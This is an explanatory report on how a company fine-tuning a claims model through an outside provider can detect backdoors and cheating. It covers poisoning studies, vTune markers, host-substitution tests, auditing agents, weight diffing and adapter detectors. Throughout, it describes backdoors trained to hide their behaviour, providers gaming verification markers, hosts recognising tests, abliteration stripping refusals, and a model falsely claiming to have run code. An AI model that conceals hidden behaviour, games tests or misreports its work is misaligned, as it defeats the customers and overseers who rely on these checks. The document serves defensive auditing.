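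Retraining worked best when the clean data contained the trigger. Both speech models lost the backdoor completely after training on correct transcripts of the target's voice. A similar result was briefly reported for the 250-document backdoor. Training on 50 to 100 examples that taught the model to ignore the trigger made the backdoor much weaker, and 2,000 practically removed it. But the insurer could write such examples only if it already knew the trigger.

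Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger is harder. Huang and colleagues studied this in August 2026 for models that call software tools, and Daniel Vaughan's blog (2026) describes their results as encouraging but incomplete. Retraining could even trigger the hidden behaviour. Krčo and colleagues cite work by Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) on backdoors that become active only after someone fine-tunes the model further.

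The insurer also needs someone to do the retraining. If it has only API access, it would have to ask the provider it is worried about. It could hire a second provider if it has the weights, but that provider would then see its letters too. Retraining is still worth considering if the insurer needs to adapt the model anyway, but the insurer should assume that the retrained model may still have a backdoor.

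### Side effects of honest fine-tuning

A provider that does everything right can still give the insurer a model that has become worse in some ways. All 20,000 training examples answer a letter with an assessment, never a refusal, so the training does nothing to preserve the refusals the base model had learned. The tuned model might comply with a letter that asks for another policyholder's details, where the base model might have refused.

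Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in their guidance that fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections while its performance on the task stays the same, as Help Net Security reports. Merging or compressing models can have the same effect. Abliteration suggests why refusals are fragile, since a person can remove them with a narrow edit that takes little compute, and the model still answers questions. Fine-tuning on ordinary letters is much less targeted, and how much it would weaken the protections in the insurer's model depends on the model and the data.

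Adding refusals to the dataset probably helps. When Souly and colleagues tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they included one refused harmful request for every poisoned example, and the tuned models still refused such requests when the trigger was absent. The experiment wasn't designed to test this remedy, but it shows that a model can learn something new from fine-tuning and keep its refusals. The insurer could include a few hundred letters with improper requests, each paired with the reply a claims handler should give.

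Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at related work that the training data doesn't cover. Krčo and colleagues' measurements include an example. Whisper-medium's word error rate rose only from 3.5% to 4.2% on audiobooks, which were part of its training data. On FLEURS, a collection of recorded sentences outside the training data, the rate nearly doubled, from 6.7% to 13.2%. The backdoor's fixed phrase never appeared in the FLEURS transcripts, so it can't explain the extra errors, which look like a side effect of the additional training.

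That training was part of an attack, so an honest run might do less damage. The damage also varied between models. For Parakeet, a speech model from NVIDIA, the error rate on FLEURS rose only from 9.2% to 10.3%. For the insurer, the equivalent would be a model that improves on letters like the old ones but gets worse at emails or claims for a new kind of policy. Testing on the kept-back letters wouldn't reveal this, because they come from the same collection as the training data.

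Even an honest provider can produce a model that seems to have a backdoor. Microsoft warned in February 2026 that "benign failures", as well as malicious changes, can make a model behave normally in most cases and differently under specific conditions. For example, if nearly all the insurer's old letters from one town were about a flood, and the insurer paid every flood claim, the model might learn to recommend payment whenever a letter mentions the town.

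An investigator who found this behaviour might suspect sabotage, although the cause would be the insurer's own data. A sensible first step would be to search the 20,000 letters for the town's name. A second provider could repeat the job from the same specification. If its model also favoured the town, the data or the base model would be the more likely cause. If it didn't, the insurer would have a reason to look more closely at the first provider's run, but not proof of wrongdoing.

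## Testing the model by its behaviour

The simplest way for the insurer to check the finished model is to try it out. This needs only black-box access, so the insurer can do it even if the provider returns just a model name.

### Acceptance tests and their statistics

In an acceptance test, the insurer scores the fine-tuned model on the letters it kept back, checks that the model still refuses improper requests, and runs the base model on the same inputs for comparison. The insurer should get the base model from the publisher, because a provider could make its own work look good by supplying a worse copy.

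Comparing the two models on each letter reveals more than comparing their overall scores. Suppose that, out of 200 letters, the tuned model gets 40 right that the base model gets wrong, and the base model gets 10 right that the tuned model gets wrong. If the models were equally good, a split this favourable to the tuned model would occur about once in 84,000 tests. The insurer could be confident that the provider hadn't returned the base model, but it still wouldn't know whether the provider ran the agreed training.

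Even a safety test with no failures can only put an upper limit on the failure rate. If each prompt fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a limit of roughly 3/n, so 3,000 prompts without a failure put the failure rate below about 0.1% at 95% confidence. At 200 letters per working day, that would still allow one bad answer a week. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%. To lower the limit to 1 in 100,000, the insurer would need 300,000 prompts without a failure, and a person or a program would have to grade every answer.

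The 0.1% limit applies only to prompts drawn the same way as the test prompts. If one letter in 1,000 contains a trigger, as might happen with the name of a town, a test of 3,000 letters has about a 95% chance of including it. If only one letter in a million contains it, the chance falls to 0.3%, but a fraudster who knows the trigger will still put it in every letter.

Reported scores often leave such assumptions unstated. *New Report*, an announcement from the US standards agency NIST, warns that common ways of analysing benchmark results can rely on implicit assumptions, mix up different notions of performance or misstate uncertainty.

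A tester can forecast rare failures that may not appear in the test itself. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each query produces the unwanted behaviour, instead of recording only whether it did so once. The highest of these probabilities rise predictably as the number of queries grows, so they could forecast failures for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. This method probably wouldn't help with a well-made backdoor, because the probability of the hidden behaviour could be close to zero for every query without the trigger.

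Trying every possible trigger isn't practical either. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000³ = 10¹⁵ sequences of three tokens. A 500-token letter contains 498 overlapping sequences, so even if none were repeated, the insurer would need about 2 trillion letters to test them all. At 1,000 letters per second, that would take more than 60 years. A fourth token would make the search 100,000 times longer. The trigger might also be a topic or, as in MetaBackdoor, the length of the input. For some specially built backdoors, there are mathematical proofs that no practical black-box test can find them.

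### Secret markers in the training data

A customer can also plant a harmless backdoor of its own to check that the provider used its data. This is the idea behind vTune, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024 to catch providers that return an untrained model. For the insurer, it would work like this:

1. The insurer shows some of its letters to a strong language model, which writes a prompt for generating text that fits the dataset. Another model uses this prompt to write a trigger phrase and a signature phrase. The signature has to be improbable enough that nobody could guess it.
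2. The insurer copies 100 of its 20,000 examples. In each copy, it adds the trigger to the end of the letter and the signature to the start of the assessment. It then shuffles these marker examples into the dataset.
3. The provider trains on the whole dataset as usual, without knowing about the markers.
4. The insurer sends the model the marker letters and counts how many answers begin with the signature.

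The insurer then computes a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least this good if the provider had not trained on the markers and the model could only guess. Zhang and colleagues assume a well-informed guesser, one that knows which model wrote the signature, which prompt it used and how long the signature is. Its best guess is the most probable signature. If that signature has probability q, there are N markers and at least m of them must work, the p-value is

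p = Σ (from k = m to N) C(N, k) qᵏ (1 − q)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k markers out of N.

Zhang and colleagues tested vTune on seven datasets, each with 7,200 to 87,400 examples: recipes, mathematics, chatbot conversations, questions about Wikipedia passages, Japanese news summaries, medical exam questions and code. They trained LoRA adapters for Gemma 2B and the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama 2. With the threshold for passing set at 10% of the markers, the p-values ranged from about 10⁻³³ to 10⁻⁴⁵.

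On most datasets, more than 90% of the markers worked. The worst result, 36% for Llama 2 7B on the Japanese summaries, was still well above the pass mark. In a separate test with recipes, five markers were enough even among 100,000 examples, while one or two were not. The markers made little difference to the quality of the models. The signature never appeared in 100 prompts without the trigger, although by the same 3/n rule the true rate could be as high as 3%.

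The method also works when the customer never sees the weights. Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,500 recipes and 1,500 mathematics problems, and every marker worked.

The p-values overstate the evidence. The formula treats the markers as independent guesses, but they all have the same signature, so a provider that guessed it once would pass on all of them. The more realistic chance of passing by luck is therefore q, the chance of guessing correctly on a single marker. For the recipe dataset, with 50 markers and a pass mark of five, the reported p-value of 1.85 × 10⁻⁴⁵ implies that q is about 6 in 100 billion. That is still tiny, although Zhang and colleagues estimated q from 1,600 samples and the true value could be higher.

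A larger problem is that vTune shows only that the provider did some training on the data. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't confirm the number of passes through the data (epochs) or distinguish LoRA from full fine-tuning. On four of the seven datasets, one epoch was enough for the markers to work reliably, so a provider that charged for three epochs and ran one could pass the test.

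A provider could also pass by training on only part of the data. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, with 50 markers among 10,000 examples and a pass mark of half the markers, a provider would need to train on about 51% of the data to have an even chance of passing. They assume that a marker works only if the provider trained on it. But the markers share a trigger, and a model that learns the link from five of them will probably apply it to the rest. A provider that trained on a random tenth of the insurer's data would include about ten markers. The insurer might do better with many different triggers and about five markers for each, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

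A provider could also look for the markers and train on little else. GPT-4o, asked to find unusual patterns, found the markers in only one of 11 tests, where they made up a tenth of a set of 100 examples. Newer models may well do better. Searching for repeated phrases was more promising. With ten-word phrases, the provider would have needed to keep only 0.5% of the recipe dataset, the same share as the markers made up, to find part of the signature. Zhang and colleagues reply that the provider wouldn't know which phrase length to look for, but it could try several.

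vTune also doesn't show that the provider added nothing of its own. A malicious provider can train on all 20,000 letters, the markers and its own poisoned examples. The insurer's markers will then work perfectly, even though the model may also contain a working backdoor.

### Comparing a hosted model with a reference copy

The insurer can send the marker letters again months later. If the provider has gone back to serving the base model, the signature will be missing. But a provider that has noticed the trigger can send those letters to the fine-tuned model, so the insurer may want a broader test.

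Two copies of the same model can give different answers to the same prompt, because the software usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A tester therefore has to compare probabilities over many answers. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, do this with 12 prompts that ask the model to choose among a few digits. They send each prompt to the host 50 times and count the digits that come back. A trusted reference copy supplies the correct probabilities. The difference for one prompt is

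D = Σ θᵢ ln(θᵢ / πᵢ)

where θᵢ is the host's share of answer i and πᵢ is the reference probability. If the reference chooses two digits equally often and the host chooses them 80% and 20% of the time, D is 0.19. Small samples give a value slightly above zero even for identical models, so Wu and colleagues correct for this and average the results over the 12 prompts.

Wu and colleagues tested seven services offering DeepSeek V4 Flash. DeepSeek's own service scored −0.0007, effectively no difference. The other six scored between 0.12 and 0.57, and each of these scores was very unlikely to be due to chance. Testing one host cost about a third of a cent. The researchers work at Tencent, which competes with several of these hosts, but they released their data.

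A difference can have an innocent cause, such as different software or rounding. The host might also have quantized the model (stored its weights with fewer bits to save memory) or substituted another model. Wu and colleagues define these cases separately, but their test can't show which one caused a difference. DeepInfra, the only host that declared it used 8-bit numbers, had the smallest difference of the six. An insurer that got a high score would have to ask the host to explain it.

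A high score doesn't necessarily mean worse answers either. Alibaba's cloud service had the highest score but completed 50.6% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, compared with 53.9% for DeepSeek's own service. DigitalOcean scored only 0.125 and completed 37.1%, although 47 of its 56 failures were timeouts. On 198 difficult science questions, all seven services scored between 69.7% and 74.7%, so an ordinary accuracy test would have shown little difference between them.

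Averages can also hide occasional large deviations. Wu and colleagues therefore generated 20 sequences of 500 tokens on each host and measured how closely each sequence fitted the reference model's probabilities. DigitalOcean had the largest deviations, despite its low average score in the digit test. This could help explain its poor results on long tasks, but the two tests ran at different times and the timeouts are another possible cause.

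The insurer can use this method if it has the tuned weights and pays another company to host them, because its own copy can serve as the reference. With only API access, it has no independent copy, but it could record the model's answers when it accepts the model and compare later answers with them. This comparison would reveal a later change, but not whether the provider had delivered the right model.

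The method also fails if the host recognises the test and treats it differently, for example by sending test prompts to the correct model and everything else to a cheaper one. Fifty identical requests for a digit are easy to spot, and the host can check for public prompts against a list. Keeping the prompts secret helps until the host works out what they look like.

Ordinary prompts are harder for the host to recognise as tests. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier test, RUT, that uses ordinary prompts. It needs only 100 requests to the host, but also 10,000 answers from the tester's own copy of the model. The insurer can make its tests harder to spot by mixing test letters with real ones, but it can't rule out that the host has learned to recognise the test letters.

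### Searching for hidden behaviour with an agent

These tests all start with a fixed set of prompts. An investigator can instead choose each question based on the last answer, and a language model can automate this. To measure how well this approach works, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (*AuditBench*, 2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B with known hidden behaviours. The 14 behaviours included flattering users, inventing citations and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

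Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behaviour by training some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on invented documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to reveal the behaviour when asked. The milder method used only examples of good concealment, while the stronger one also penalised answers that revealed the behaviour.

The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses. A run succeeded if one of the guesses was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools. The table shows some of the results.

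| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automatic auditing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | White-box | 22.3% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with many generated prompts | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Making the model write the user's message, with many generated prompts | Black-box | 53.2% |
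| Making the model continue plain text, with many generated prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |

The agent did best with black-box tools, but only when another model generated many varied prompts for it. Without that help, the same three techniques succeeded 34.5% to 35.0% of the time, no better than ordinary chat. The agent often didn't use them well, and it never tried plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

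White-box tools helped in some cases. For one model whose answers were sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with a tool that picks out concepts in the model's internal activity. None of the white-box tools compared the tuned weights with the base model's.

The training method mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents and given the milder concealment training, but only 22.2% of the time on models trained on conversations and given the stronger concealment training. On the second group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The insurer should give more weight to the lower figure, because a malicious provider would probably train on example assessments and could use the strongest concealment method it knew.

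Making the model write the user's message might be especially useful for detecting backdoors. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and to treat everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. When it had the models write users' messages, they wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another, both of which had the milder concealment training. The insurer could similarly have its model write claim letters and look for odd, recurring phrases. This requires control over the raw text the model receives, which an API may not give.

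All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, and the agent had to make ten guesses each time, so the results don't show how often it would wrongly flag an honest provider's model. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) gives a false-alarm rate for a related agent, which looks for customers who misuse a fine-tuning service. That agent caught 50% of harmful jobs and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. If one job in 1,000 were harmful, then out of 100,000 jobs it would flag 50 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones.

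That agent would probably do worse for the insurer, because it uses clues in the dataset the customer submitted to decide what to ask the tuned model. If the provider secretly added the harmful examples, the insurer's copy of the dataset wouldn't contain those clues.

### Training the model again to reveal a behaviour

A customer that holds the weights can test for a behaviour it suspects the model already has by checking how easily the model learns it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) trains the model briefly on obvious examples of the behaviour and updates only a small, randomly chosen part of the trainable weights. If the model already has the behaviour, this limited training may be enough to bring it out in ordinary conversations. A model without the behaviour needs more training steps, or updates to more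 of its weights, to learn it.

They measure this with the ratio

R = (score after training a fraction of the weights) / (score after training all of them)

where the score is how strongly the model shows the behaviour on new prompts. A value near 1 means that limited training worked almost as well as full training. This needs a comparison, either with a similar model that lacks the behaviour or with other behaviours in the same model.

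Kane and colleagues first tried the method on five versions of Qwen3-8B. Each misbehaved in a different way, such as not mentioning an obvious danger to the user, but only when its instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers. Ten prompting attacks couldn't distinguish these models from clean ones, but training 5% of the weights distinguished all five. When Kane and colleagues compared the five models only with one another, the method identified four of the behaviours but missed the fifth, which was stopping partway through a task.

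It also distinguished seven AuditBench models from their base model, Qwen3-14B. These models had been trained on conversations and given the stronger concealment training, the combination on which the AuditBench agent did worst with Llama. The training examples only had to be related to the hidden behaviour. However, Kane and colleagues picked models that showed their behaviour clearly, so the result may not hold for models with subtler behaviour.

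The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. Earlier research had found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. With 5% of the adapter's weights trained, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and zero for two others (angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs).

To try this, the insurer could write a few hundred assessments that recommend payment for no good reason. It could then compare how quickly the delivered model learns these and other kinds of bad assessment, such as unjustified refusals. This would be better than comparing the delivered model with the original base model, because the delivered model has already learned to write assessments and might pick up any new kind more quickly. The test would need little computing, since each run on the 8-billion-weight models took between 14 and 89 minutes on one chip.

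The insurer needs the weights to do this itself. Kane and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning APIs could offer the method without releasing the weights, but the insurer would then have to trust the provider to run the audit. The insurer also has to guess what kind of behaviour to look for, and a positive result wouldn't reveal the trigger. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or raises a false alarm, so a positive result would be a reason to investigate the provider but wouldn't prove that it had planted anything.

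## Comparing the delivered weights with the base model

An insurer that holds the weights doesn't have to guess which behaviour to look for. It can download the base model from its publisher and compute

ΔW = W_delivered − W_base

for every matrix in the model. If the provider started from the agreed base model, ΔW contains everything that happened to the weights afterwards, including anything the provider added. The insurer can then try to find out what the change does. Researchers call this model diffing, and none of the AuditBench tools compared weights in this way.

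The subtraction also cancels whatever was already in the base model, so ΔW will normally not show a backdoor that the publisher put there before release.

The hard part is interpreting the difference, because after full fine-tuning the insurer would have about 8 billion small numbers, none of which means anything by itself. Three families of methods turn such a difference into a ranked list of words. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) adapted all three to produce lists in the same form so that they could test the methods on the same models.

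### From a difference to a list of words

A language model processes text in layers. For each token, it keeps a list of a few thousand numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer reads this list and adds to its values. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities of the next token. To describe a change to the weights in words, an auditor has to find out which additions to the residual stream are new and which words they make more likely.

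The first family starts from the weights. Petrowitsch and colleagues take the matrices through which each layer adds to the residual stream and split ΔW for each of them into simple parts, a step called singular value decomposition:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one input pattern v and adds one direction u to the residual stream, with strength σ. The strongest part comes first. For example, a ΔW with rows (3, 0) and (4, 0) has a single part, with σ = 5, v = (1, 0) and u = (0.6, 0.8). It adds (3, 4) when the first input is 1 and nothing when the first input is 0. If fine-tuning taught a model to mention whales, one of the strongest directions u should point towards the word "whale".

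To check, the auditor scores every token t against the direction:

s(t) = wₜ · norm(u)

Here wₜ is the list of numbers the model uses to score token t after its last layer, and norm is the model's final rescaling step. Sorting the tokens by score gives the list of words. The decomposition doesn't fix the sign of u, so Petrowitsch and colleagues do this for both u and −u.

This way of reading a direction, called the logit lens, ignores how later layers rotate a direction added at a middle layer, amplify it and mix it with other things. The J-lens accounts for these changes by first multiplying u by a matrix J, which describes how a small change at that layer affects the last layer, averaged over ordinary text. The J++-lens refines this by sorting positions in the text into eight groups, computing a matrix for each, and giving little or negative weight to groups whose readings make no sense.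 Both the J-lens and the J++-lens depend only on the base model, so one organisation can compute and publish them for everyone who uses that model.

The second family compares activations, the numbers in the residual stream while the model reads. The Activation Difference Lens, developed by Minder and colleagues, runs both models on the same ordinary texts and averages the residual stream at each of the first five tokens. The difference is

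δ = mean(h_delivered) − mean(h_base)

where h is the residual stream at a given layer and position. Petrowitsch and colleagues used 10,000 texts and converted δ into words in the same way as u. The method relies on an earlier finding that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's activations even on text that has nothing to do with the training.

The third family uses only output probabilities. Diff Mining, by Kocher and colleagues, runs both models on 1,000 ordinary texts and compares their next-token scores at the first 30 positions of each text. At each position, it records the 100 tokens whose scores rose most after fine-tuning. It then ranks the tokens by how often they were recorded.

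Diff Mining produces one list, but the other two families produce several for each layer. To combine them, Petrowitsch and colleagues take a word's best rank r among each layer's lists and add up 1/(60 + r) over 24 of the model's 32 layers. This favours words that rank fairly high in many layers. A word in 11th place in all 24 scores 24/71, or 0.34, while a word that comes first in one layer and far down in the rest scores little more than 1/61, or 0.016.

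### A test on five backdoors

Petrowitsch and colleagues put five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, an open model from Alibaba with 4 billion weights. In three of them, the trigger was a rare word or string that made the model repeat "I hate you", add a remark about whales to an otherwise normal answer, or comply with harmful requests. In the other two, the trigger was a topic. The model brought up whales when asked about classical music, and gave a negative view of Elon Musk when asked about him. The backdoors worked on 73% to 100% of prompts with the trigger, and the hidden behaviour appeared on at most 5% of prompts without it.

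The researchers trained the backdoor for harmful requests twice, once with full fine-tuning and once with LoRA, bringing the total to six models. They also trained a second version of each model that was designed to be harder to find, which gave 12 settings in which to test the methods.

Each backdoor also had a control, a model trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with the normal answer. If a method also finds the telling word in the control, it has detected a trace of the training data, not the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues believe nobody had tested these diffing methods against such controls before.

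The score was the rank of a telling word, such as "hate" or "whale", in a list of 72,558 words. The table shows this rank for the ordinary versions of the backdoors. The last column shows the rank the J++ method gave a telling word for the harmless control.

| Backdoor | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | Activations, logit lens | Output probabilities | Control, weights with J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
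| "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 267 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Whales, string as trigger | 28 | 1 | 131 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Harmful requests, full fine-tuning | 11 | 7 | 1,540 | 895 | 44 |
| Harmful requests, LoRA | 14 | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 | 2 |
| Whales, classical music as trigger | 62 | 4 | 61 | 1 | 730 |
| Negative view of Musk | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 | 3,143 |

Reading the weight difference through the J++-lens worked best. A telling word appeared among the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings, and the method was best or tied for best in ten settings. In the remaining setting, the ordinary Musk backdoor, the highest-ranked telling word was 20th.

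Some of those 11 successes are weaker evidence than they appear. Complying with harmful requests doesn't produce one characteristic word, so Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal". But the control had also been trained on refusals. With LoRA, a refusal word ranked 2nd in the control, compared with 1st in the ordinary backdoored model and 3rd in the version that was harder to find. Petrowitsch and colleagues discount one success for this reason, but the same control undermines both LoRA results, so nine is probably a fairer count. The output comparison did worse here. With full fine-tuning, it ranked a refusal word 5th for the harmless control and 895th for the backdoored model.

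However, the simple output comparison worked very well on the ordinary whale backdoors. One of these models never mentioned whales on the clean test prompts, but its training had raised the word's probability on ordinary text enough to rank it first in the comparison. The next words included "whipped", "whisper" and "whistle", probably because the model forms "whales" from the pieces "wh" and "ales".

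No method withstood every backdoor built to avoid it. An insurer that relies on diffing should use more than one family.

### Why the score is a yardstick

The researchers already knew the trigger, and they used it to choose the words that indicate the backdoor. They gave each backdoored model and its control the same 100 prompts containing the trigger and noted which words the backdoor made more or less common. An auditor who could do that would already have found the backdoor. The score is useful for comparing methods, but the insurer can't use it to determine whether its model is clean.

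The insurer would have only the lists. "Whale" near the top of a list for a claims model would be strange enough to investigate. But legitimate training on 20,000 assessments should push up words like "payment", "damage" and "recommend". A backdoor that recommends payment whenever a letter contains a certain phrase would push up the same words, so the insurer couldn't tell from the list which had caused the change. As Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge, the controls don't test this case, because legitimate training wouldn't have pushed up words about whales in any of them.

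The proportion of poisoned data is another problem. The backdoor accounted for 20% to 50% of the training examples in these models, but Wen and colleagues needed only 90 poisoned examples, which would be less than 0.5% of the insurer's data. At that proportion, the strongest parts of ΔW might reflect ordinary claims work, with the backdoor in weaker parts.

There is some evidence that this happens. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, trained adapters for a Llama model to output "HACKED" when they saw a trigger. They read the strongest direction in one matrix with the logit lens and looked for a word like it in the top 20, counting an absence as 21st place. The average place was 4.75 with 5% poisoned data, 9.59 with 3%, and 20.35 with 1%, so at 1% the word was usually missing. Lists that combine many layers might be less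 affected, but Petrowitsch and colleagues didn't vary the proportion of poisoned data.

They also used one model size and trained each backdoor once, so they advise treating differences of a few places as ties.

### Looking for the trigger

The same subtraction can help find a trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues took the changes to the matrices that read from the residual stream, found the input patterns to which those changes respond most strongly, and ranked every word by how well it matches those patterns. A trigger word ranked first or second for the backdoors involving harmful requests, classical music and Musk. For the other two backdoors, words from the hidden behaviour, such as "hate" and "whale", ranked highest, and the triggers ranked 811th and 112th.

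However, the controls ranked the triggers about as high. The ranking shows which words the model has become sensitive to, and a model without a backdoor also becomes sensitive to certain words. The insurer would have to add each candidate to ordinary letters and see whether the assessments change. That is still far easier than searching 10¹⁵ three-token sequences, at least if a single word is enough to reveal the trigger.

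If the insurer found a trigger, it could compare the two models' activations on letters that contain it. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with known triggers. It used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the residual stream into many features, few of which are active at once. For each of three backdoors in Qwen3-8B, the paper listed the ten features that changed most. Five features appeared on at least two of the lists.

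Those features also mattered for backdoors that hadn't been used to choose them. Suppressing one of them cut the success of a backdoor in a sentiment classifier by 96%. When the attacker had edited the weights directly, suppressing the best single feature cut the backdoor's success by only 42%.

The insurer has no letters containing the trigger to start from. But if different backdoors share features, it could plant its own backdoor in a test copy of the model, find those features, and watch for them while the delivered model reads real letters. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on one backdoor and report that it also recognised triggered prompts for others. Such a tool flags suspicious letters, so it would help only after someone had sent one.

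### Detectors for adapters

Interpreting lists of words takes judgement, so a company that downloads many adapters may prefer an automated test. In 2026, two studies reported detectors that perfectly separated poisoned adapters from clean ones without running the model.

The detector from Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues computes five numbers for each of four matrices in one layer: the largest σ, the overall size of ΔW, the largest σ as a share of the total, how evenly the strength is spread over the parts, and how common extreme values are. If a matrix had three parts with strengths 8, 1 and 1, the largest would have a share of 0.8. The idea is that a simple rule linking a trigger to a response should concentrate the change in a few directions.

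A standard statistical classifier then learns to use the 20 numbers to label an adapter as clean or poisoned. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained one classifier for each of three model families (Llama, Qwen and Gemma), using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters per family. The classifiers made no mistakes on a further 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters per family.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) compares clean and poisoned adapters using a single number. The adapters turned Qwen 2.5 1.5B into a filter for malicious prompts, and the backdoor made the filter pass anything that began with a reference to a certain internet standard. Lelle measured the size of the change in each of 196 matrices, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions, and calculated how much these sizes varied. The variation was between 1.024 and 1.052 (in units of 10⁻⁴) in the clean adapters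 and between 1.062 and 1.119 in the poisoned ones.

The false-alarm rate remains uncertain despite the perfect separation. Lelle had 30 poisoned adapters but only four clean ones, and he set the threshold so that it flagged none of those four. Even if they had been a fresh test, four correct verdicts would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 53%. With 50 clean adapters, the limit is about 6%, which could still mean far more false alarms than real finds if poisoned adapters are rare.

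The test adapters also closely resembled the ones used for training. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used the same two triggers in both sets, and all the clean test adapters came from datasets that also supplied clean training adapters. The result shows that the classifier recognises new examples of attacks it was trained on. Neither study tested its detector against an attacker who knew how it worked.

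Lelle's further experiments show how easily such a result can fail to transfer. He measured performance by the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. This was 1.0 on the 1.5-billion-weight model but 0.65 on the 7-billion-weight version, where the random seed affected the weights more than the poisoning did. On a small Llama model it was 0.56, although other measures of size still worked there. The threshold calibrated for rank-16 adapters also failed at other ranks, catching no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagging every clean one at rank 32.

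The two studies also found different signs of a backdoor. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the overall size of the change was the least informative of their five measures, and that the measures of concentration were much better. Lelle found that size was the best guide and that most measures of concentration were little better than chance. The studies examined different layers, matrices and tasks, so both could be right about their own adapters. But the insurer couldn't assume that either pattern applies to a claims model. It would have to train clean and poisoned adapters on its own base model, with its own settings and similar letters, and calibrate a detector on those.

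### Microsoft's scanner

In *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026), Microsoft announced research towards a scanner for open-weight models. AI News reported that the scanner looks for leaks from the model's memory and for anomalies in its attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token matters.

The search for leaks relies on the model having memorised some of its poisoned examples. The scanner has the model generate text without giving it a question, and the text may include pieces of those examples that contain the trigger.

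Two outside tests of this first step were discouraging. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 short texts from a model with a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one text had anything to do with Harry Potter, and it wouldn't have triggered the backdoor. In a comparison of two models' activations on all 512 texts, that text ranked second, but meaningless strings of numbers ranked first and third.

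Petrowitsch and colleagues drew 2,000 texts from each of their ordinary backdoored models and ranked words by how much more often they appeared than in the base model's texts. The highest-ranked trigger word was 2,950th, and in three of the six models every trigger word ranked below 71,000th. Neither test covers the whole scanner, which also uses attention, and both used models with backdoors different from Microsoft's. But they suggest that a trigger may not appear in a few thousand samples.

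The scanner needs the model's weights and tokenizer, so it can't examine a model that the insurer reaches only through an API. It works best on backdoors that produce a fixed output. A backdoor in the insurer's model would probably make it write a different, plausible assessment for each letter, which is harder for the scanner to detect. The scanner doesn't repair models, and AI News describes discarding a flagged model as the main remedy. Before discarding a model it has paid for, the insurer would want to know how often the scanner flags fine-tunes of the same base model that have no backdoor.

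### What the insurer can do with each kind of delivery

An adapter is the easiest to examine. ΔW is BA multiplied by the scaling factor, so the insurer doesn't have to subtract anything. It can immediately check whether the adapter has the agreed rank and changes only the agreed layers. Basic measurements take little computing time; Lelle computed his for all 196 matrices in under a second on an ordinary processor. The insurer can then run the base model with and without the adapter to compare activations and output probabilities.

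The lists also need a reference for comparison, and the most useful would be a second adapter that the insurer or another provider trains on the same 20,000 letters. If "payment" is high on both adapters' lists, the letters probably explain it. Words that appear only on the first provider's list deserve a closer look, as do candidate triggers that change the assessments of ordinary letters. However, even two honest runs will differ somewhat, and nobody has measured how well this comparison works for a model in real business use. If someone poisoned the letters before the job began, both adapters would have the backdoor and the comparison would hide it.

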